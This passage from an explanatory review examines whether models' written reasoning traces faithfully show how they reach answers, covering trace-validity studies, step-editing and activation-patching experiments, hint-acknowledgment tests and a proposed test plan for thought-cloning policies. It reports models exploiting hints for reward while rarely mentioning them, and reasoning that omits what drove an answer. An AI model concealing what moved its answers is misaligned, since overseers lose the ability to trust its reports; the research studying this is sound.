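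In these cases, the model may have followed its written steps and reached the right answer by luck, so they don't show that it computed its answers in some hidden way. On the hardest problems, 377 of the 750 invalid traces had a step that used the wrong quantity. In 234 of those, the wrong quantity or the result of the step happened to equal the right one, and in 119 a later multiplication by zero erased the mistake. Most of the other traces were malformed.

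Traces can also suggest more planning than there is. The training traces contained only the calculations needed for the answer, and so did the model's, but the question in training always concerned the last quantity in the chain. When Puduppully and colleagues asked about an earlier quantity in larger problems, the share of correctly answered problems with unnecessary calculations rose from 1.3% to 9.6%. Nearly all of these calculations led towards the quantity the original question had asked for. This is causal confusion again, because "stop at the answer" and "continue to the end of the chain" had always produced the same traces in training.

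Reinforcement learning can make a model's answers more accurate while making its traces less likely to be valid. When Valmeekam and colleagues rewarded their random-wall model for correct routes, its accuracy on familiar mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of correct routes with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%.

In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) argue from results like these that people should stop treating such text as showing how a model thinks. They accept that the text improves performance, but object that it need not lead to the answer in any way a reader could follow, so a plausible trace creates false confidence. However, an invalid trace may still influence the answer. Finding out whether it does requires changing the trace to see whether the answer changes.

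### Changing the reasoning of a trained model

*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) describes two interventions. One replaces the whole chain of thought with an ellipsis, and the other inserts a mistake that implies the opposite answer. If the model's answer stays the same, it probably didn't depend on the chain.

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, use a more precise version:

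1. The model answers a question correctly in at least three written steps.
2. The experimenter alters one step, for example by changing a number or asserting a wrong conclusion.
3. The experimenter deletes everything after that step.
4. The model continues from there, and the experimenter compares the new answer with the old one.

They applied this to Gemma-2-9B, a language model from Google.

| Questions | Usual accuracy (%) | Altered step led to a wrong answer (%) |
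|---|---|---|
| School word problems | 86.5 | 3.9 |
| Exam questions | 74.8 | 22.3 |
| Hard reasoning tasks | 57.9 | 40.9 |

The type of alteration also differed between the rows, but that difference doesn't explain the pattern. False statements led to wrong answers in only 6.5% of the school problems, while altered numbers led to wrong answers in 64.5% of the harder arithmetic problems. Jia and Mu conclude that written reasoning has little effect on the answer in easy tasks but constrains it in hard ones.

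An unchanged answer is ambiguous, though, because the model may have ignored the planted error or noticed and corrected it. Jia and Mu had another language model judge which of these Gemma had done. Among the cases where Gemma answered correctly, the share judged as ignoring the error ranged from 4% to 89%, depending on the judge's instructions. Only the share of wrong answers was stable. Two human annotators thought the judge had overcounted corrections under its original instructions, but they could not see corrections that Gemma made without writing them down.

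Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, instead change the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally) without changing the text. In their tasks, the model follows a chain of two to six lookups among made-up words and states the result of each. They run the model again with one fact changed, save its activations at the step that uses this fact, and insert them at the same step in the original run. If the model uses the step, its answer should change to one they can predict.

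In Qwen3-4B, this happened for 76.9% of steps, compared with 11.3% when Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane inserted the activations at a random position. Editing the text of the same steps gave 88.2%. They infer that text editing overstates how much a model relies on its reasoning. Some of the difference may come from the method, because the original word is still in the text and can weaken the effect of the inserted activations. Even inserting activations to change the underlying fact, instead of the step, altered the answer only 83% of the time.

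The smaller Qwen3-1.7B used its steps less as the chains grew longer. The rate fell from 68.4% for two lookups to 29.7% for six. Jia and Mu, by contrast, found that reasoning matters more on harder tasks. The weaker model may have lost track of its steps. We can't assume that a system uses its reasoning on a problem just because the problem is hard.

The position of the edit also matters. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) measured how likely each answer was after every step of reasoning. Models often settled on an answer within a single step, well before the reasoning ended, and later steps didn't change it. Stopping at that point shortened the reasoning by up to 55% with almost no loss of accuracy. An experimenter who edits only the last steps could wrongly conclude that the reasoning has no effect on the answer, when earlier steps had determined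 it.

### Whether models mention what moved them

Reasoning can influence an answer and still leave out something important. In the usual test for this, a model answers a multiple-choice question, then answers it again with a hint towards a particular option, such as a remark that the user favours it. If the model switches to that option, the experimenter checks whether its reasoning mentions the hint.

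Chen, Benton and colleagues ran this test in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%, as Young reports in *Lie to Me* (2026). Models that learned to exploit hints for reward through reinforcement learning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

Young repeated the test with 12 reasoning models whose weights are public, using 498 questions and six kinds of hint. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training predicted its rate better than its size did. But three ways of classifying the same responses gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

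In a rough keyword count, acknowledgments of the hint appeared in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young takes this as a sign that models suppress the information. The difference may instead arise because a short answer leaves out most of the reasoning. In either case, someone who sees only the answer will miss the hint's influence.

The problem also occurs without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looks for contradictions on ordinary prompts, such as a model giving the same answer to two logically opposed questions with a different justification for each. Models trained to reason were more faithful than others, but not entirely faithful.

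All this resembles the stocking shoppers, who gave sensible reasons but didn't mention the position of the stockings. A driving policy that brakes for the bakery awning could likewise write "slowing for the school zone", and someone reading its log would not learn that it was responding to the awning.

### A test plan

Anyone who claims that recorded thoughts improved a policy should be able to report five tests. The example is the driver outside the school and a policy trained on her driving and spoken remarks.

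1. Train a policy without the remarks that has the same size, demonstrations and computation per action. If it does as well, the remarks were unnecessary.
2. Give another policy the same information in a different form, such as a numerical code for "limit", "children" or "camera". If it does as well, the information helped and the language did not.
3. Swap the remarks between recordings, keeping their length and style. If the policy improves as much as with the right remarks, it did not learn her reasons from them.
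4. Edit the policy's written thoughts while it drives. Writing "no children" when children are present should make it less likely to brake, if the thought matters.
5. Test it on streets at several distances from the recorded one, while keeping the driving equally difficult. A constant advantage means that the policy is better overall, and only a growing one means that it is less brittle.

The swap should include remarks from both unrelated places and similar streets, because those from unrelated places may be easy for the policy to ignore. The test also needs a policy without remarks for comparison. Valmeekam and colleagues report no routes-only result for models trained on random-wall mazes, so it isn't clear how much either kind of log helped those models.

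Tests should insert both correct and wrong thoughts, since a correct thought may help even where a wrong one does no harm. *Ablate-to-Validate* (2026) tested models that process images by replacing their intermediate tokens with correct, random or empty ones. When the tokens were discrete codes for depth, correct ones helped greatly and random ones did severe damage, but replacing continuous tokens made much less difference. Robot policies that reason in internal numerical states especially need this test, because people can't read those states.

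Each comparison also needs several training runs. Puduppully and colleagues trained the same model twice on the same kind of correct traces, and its accuracy on the hardest problems was 58.0% in one run and 47.3% in the other.

The swapping and editing tests can give different results. If training on swapped remarks fails but editing remarks at run time changes nothing, the policy learned from the remarks in training but doesn't rely on the ones it writes. An engineer can then turn off the writing to save time, but shouldn't treat the remarks as a log of why the car braked.

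### Procedure cloning and Thought Cloning

Neither of the two methods that made the case for training on thoughts has been through the whole plan.

| Test | Procedure cloning | Thought Cloning |
|---|---|---|
| Equal size | Partly run, against a network with repeated planning steps | Passed, against a slightly larger plain clone |
| Equal information | Passed in larger mazes, against the search record as a side task | Not run |
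| Swapped thoughts | Not run | Not run |
| Edited thoughts | Not run | Partly run, with correct thoughts only |
| Graded distance | New mazes and altered games, but no scale | Run, but longer missions were also harder |

The missing tests would probably change little for procedure cloning in mazes. The transformers that Valmeekam and colleagues trained could look back at the maze when they wrote the route, so they could ignore the log. Yang and colleagues' maze policy can't ignore the search, because it reads its move off the last snapshot of it. The tests would be more informative for the robot arms and Atari games, where the policy also sees the current image. Valmeekam and colleagues add that studies of this kind, including the one on procedure cloning, did not analyse whether their models' traces were correct.

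The gap is more serious for Thought Cloning. The agent does act on its thoughts, but its action generator also sees the mission and the surroundings, and training on thoughts may have helped for reasons unrelated to their content. If an agent trained on thoughts from other missions succeeded just as often, Hu and Clune's explanation would be in doubt. This experiment could use the existing million trajectories, as could one that replaced the thoughts with numerical codes.
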